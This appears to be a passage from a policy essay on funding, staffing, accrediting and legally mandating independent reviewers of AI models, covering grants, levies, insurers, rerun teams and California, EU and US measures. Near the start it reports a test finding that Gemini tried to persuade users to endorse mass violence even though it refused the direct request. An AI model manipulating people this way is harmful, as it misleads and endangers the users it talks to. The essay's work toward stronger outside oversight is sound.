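Founders Pledge, a grantmaker for charities, thinks the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the EU's safety standards and has paid non-profits to help the office. FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. In an earlier test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused a direct request for the same thing. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage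 points. Another non-profit, Apart Research, received $200,000 for a six-month task force.

These look like excellent uses of the money, since one outside test apparently changed how a major developer's model behaves. But $500,000 would pay for only one to two researchers for a year on METR's pay scale. Someone who joins a six-month task force has to start looking for another job almost immediately, and the person who knows how the test works may have left by the time the developer releases another model.

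General support is better than project grants for keeping staff. An organisation can use it to employ a biologist between model releases, whereas a project grant usually ends with the project. In October 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in general support to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Several years of general support would suit reviewing particularly well, because nobody knows in advance when a developer will need a review or have an accident.

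Grants are vulnerable to donors losing interest. METR has also made its own fundraising harder by refusing gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, though it used to accept some. This was probably the right decision, but those employees are among the people most likely to understand why its work matters and to have money to give.

A levy on developers would be steadier. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would grow with developers' capital spending and wouldn't depend on anyone finding a fault. At $500,000 a person, a $50 million contribution would pay for 100 posts. Reviewers could still lack job security if the fund spent everything on separate contracts, so it should reserve some money for salaries.

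Insurers could be another steady source of funding for reviews. Koivula and Tlaie take Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as their model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected boilers and insured them. An insurer has a reason to pay for inspections because it loses money when it misses a fault. Koivula and Tlaie would like AI insurers to charge less to developers that pass a credible review, but they concede that AI risks are harder to insure because one failure could affect everybody at once. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require audits of the developers that governments buy from. That would give developers a commercial reason to pay for reviews they might otherwise skip.

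### Repeating other people's results as a job

AI could copy an unusual post from economics, the data editor, which the American Economic Association has had since 2018. Before one of the association's journals publishes an accepted paper, the data editor's team, mostly students at Cornell University, runs the paper's code and compares the output with the reported numbers. The students are paid for this work whether or not they find anything new.

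Herbert and colleagues showed what can happen when nobody has this job. They had students try to reproduce papers published over about a decade in one of the association's journals. Of 162 attempts on eligible papers, 69 reproduced the results fully and another 68 partly. The students couldn't attempt 98 of the 303 papers in the study because the data were confidential or proprietary.

*Reproducibility in Management Science* by Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence on how a journal can improve reproducibility. More than 700 reviewers helped check nearly 500 articles from *Management Science*, which began requiring authors to disclose their data and code in 2019. Before then, only 12 per cent of articles came with these materials, and reviewers could largely reproduce 55 per cent of those, or about 7 per cent of all articles. Under the new policy, they could largely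 reproduce 68 per cent of all articles, and more than 95 per cent of those whose data and software they could get.

Most of that improvement came from making authors hand over their materials, and a standing rerun team for AI would depend on developers handing over theirs. The team would also miss faults like the scoring bug in the hacking test, but it would be cheap. At two days per rerun, four engineers could do about 440 a year, enough to repeat all 40 of the evaluations assumed earlier for eleven different models. At $4,000 each, those reruns would cost about $1.8 million. In practice the engineers would spend a lot of time asking developers for missing files, but even half as many reruns would be far more than outsiders do now.

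An organisation that can't afford a separate team could set aside staff time for reruns instead. If METR's 25 named technical staff each spent a tenth of their working days on reruns, they could do about 275 a year. The organisation would have to protect that time, because rerunning old tests will always seem less urgent than preparing for upcoming launches. Making reruns the whole job of two or three people would be safer.

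Rerunning published evaluations is also a good way to train reviewers. A newcomer who spends six months making other people's evaluations work will learn about token limits, faulty scoring code and badly written tasks, and a more experienced colleague can check the result against the published score. The volunteers who rebuild evaluations for Abbas and colleagues' public collection already learn some of this. Paying them would open the work to people who can't afford to volunteer.

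### Telling who is qualified

Even a buyer with plenty of money may not know whom to hire. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell from outside whether a company is equipped to do this kind of work, and he would build accreditation first. Large companies now rely on reputation and call one of a few familiar firms. Fathom has an interest in the matter because it promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. Brown's complaint is still plausible, given how young the field is.

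Without credentials to rely on, employers have to test applicants themselves. METR uses coding exercises, take-home tasks, interviews and usually about two days of work on site. This probably shows ability better than a certificate would, but it is slow and doesn't help a regulator who needs to compare ten organisations.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels of certificate and separate endorsements for specialties. The programme would need criteria for awarding certificates. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to work out with the client what "good" means every time, because no clear standards exist. An exam written now could easily reward knowledge of procedures that are out of date a year later.

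A practical test would stay useful for longer. An accrediting body could give each applicant 20 models, half of them with a hidden fault, and ask which ones were faulty. A team that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. The body would have to keep preparing new models because the answers would leak. The planted faults might also be easier to find than real ones. Even so, a regulator would learn more from an applicant's score than from its list of past clients.

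The field also has to combine two kinds of expertise. Financial auditors and product inspectors understand evidence, independence and what it means to sign a written opinion, while AI researchers know how models fail. Fathom argues that neither group can do the job alone. If an experienced auditor and an AI researcher audited a developer together, the work could train both of them, although the first few audits would take longer.

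Qualified reviewers' knowledge can go out of date quickly. METR's six researchers at Anthropic should have less trouble with this than most, because Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Secondments from developers to reviewers would also bring in current knowledge. But seconded staff will want to return to their employer, so they should probably work on reviews of other companies. Those companies may object to showing their models to a rival's employee.

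Legal risk deters some people from becoming reviewers. The law is mostly unsettled on whether the reviewer, the developer or the company using the system is liable if an approved system later harms someone. Brown wants specialist insurance for reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for reviewers who act in good faith, on condition that they follow established practice. The condition matters because a reviewer who could never be liable would have less reason to be careful.

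### What the laws ask of reviewers

California has gone furthest in writing reviewers into law, but its rules are unfinished. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers of large models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 on IVOs and AB 1405 on a public registry of AI auditors.

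| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does about reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Sets up a framework for IVOs that assess AI systems for safety and risk |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity |
| California expert group's report | Recommendations | Would require independent testing at every stage, by licensed reviewers |
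| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Asks developers that sign it to let qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Would put testing requirements and IVOs into federal law |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

Newsom then ordered the state to speed up, and its Government Operations Agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A developer that wants a state-approved reviewer before its next release will therefore have to wait.

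Under the same order, four experts considered whether California should go further, and their report came out on 18 November. They recommend that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during training would address Apollo Research's complaint that tests of a finished model come too late, but it would need many more reviewer-days than testing before release.

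California would license reviewers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts also want the state to consider assigning reviewers to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Assignment should relieve some of the pressure on reviewers to stay on good terms with developers, which Rif Saurous of METR described to a state Senate hearing in October. But state officials need technical skill themselves to judge a reviewer's, so California would be competing for the same scarce people while paying government salaries.

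The experts suggest a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public computing project intended to widen access to AI. Academics might eventually use those computers to test models. But the surcharge seems badly aimed, because it makes audits more expensive and would raise nothing from METR, which charges no fees. A charge on computing power or capital spending would raise money without discouraging anyone from hiring a reviewer.

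Some other proposals would create more work for reviewers. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The public will presumably want outsiders to investigate the worst incidents. How much of this becomes law depends on the legislature and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut models down.

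Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe. If a developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators may not be available, but it means that a shortage of reviewers weakens the commitment. It also gives developers that would prefer to avoid independent testing little reason to advertise widely for evaluators.

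Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI has said it supports the provision on IVOs. In September, the bill's supporters were still asking for a committee vote. Until Congress acts, the nearest thing to a federal rule is the one-page accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House that month. Donald Trump called it "morally binding". It encourages each company to find an outside auditor or evaluator, but there is no penalty for companies that don't.

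Demand is growing abroad too. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If they all start requiring it at about the same time, they will turn to the same few dozen organisations.

### Whether mandates lead to box-ticking

As mentioned in the previous section, O'Shaughnessy worries that companies do the minimum when they commission a review only because the law requires it. A shortage of reviewers would make this worse. Suppose reviewers can do 20 thorough evaluations a year and a new law demands 60. If the number of reviewers grows by half, they can spend only half as long on each evaluation as before. Each review will then be less likely to find anything, even though the developers have obeyed the law.

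Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, replies that voluntary testing can be superficial too, with companies testing a model to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. A voluntary system also does nothing about a developer that refuses to take part, which may be the one that most needs a review.

Gujarat's pollution audits provide evidence for both sides. The audits happened because the law required them for every plant in the experiment, and the false reports under the old system strongly support O'Shaughnessy's argument. But auditors were far more honest under the new system, which had the same legal requirement, because of its rules about who did the audits and who checked them.

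An AI law could first cover a few models near a danger threshold, where mistakes matter most, and expand as the supply of reviewers grows. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality, which should discourage careless work. A law can also require developers to provide things that are hard to fake, such as working code. For instance, a regulator could pick ten of a developer's evaluations at random and send engineers to rerun them, at a cost of about $40,000.
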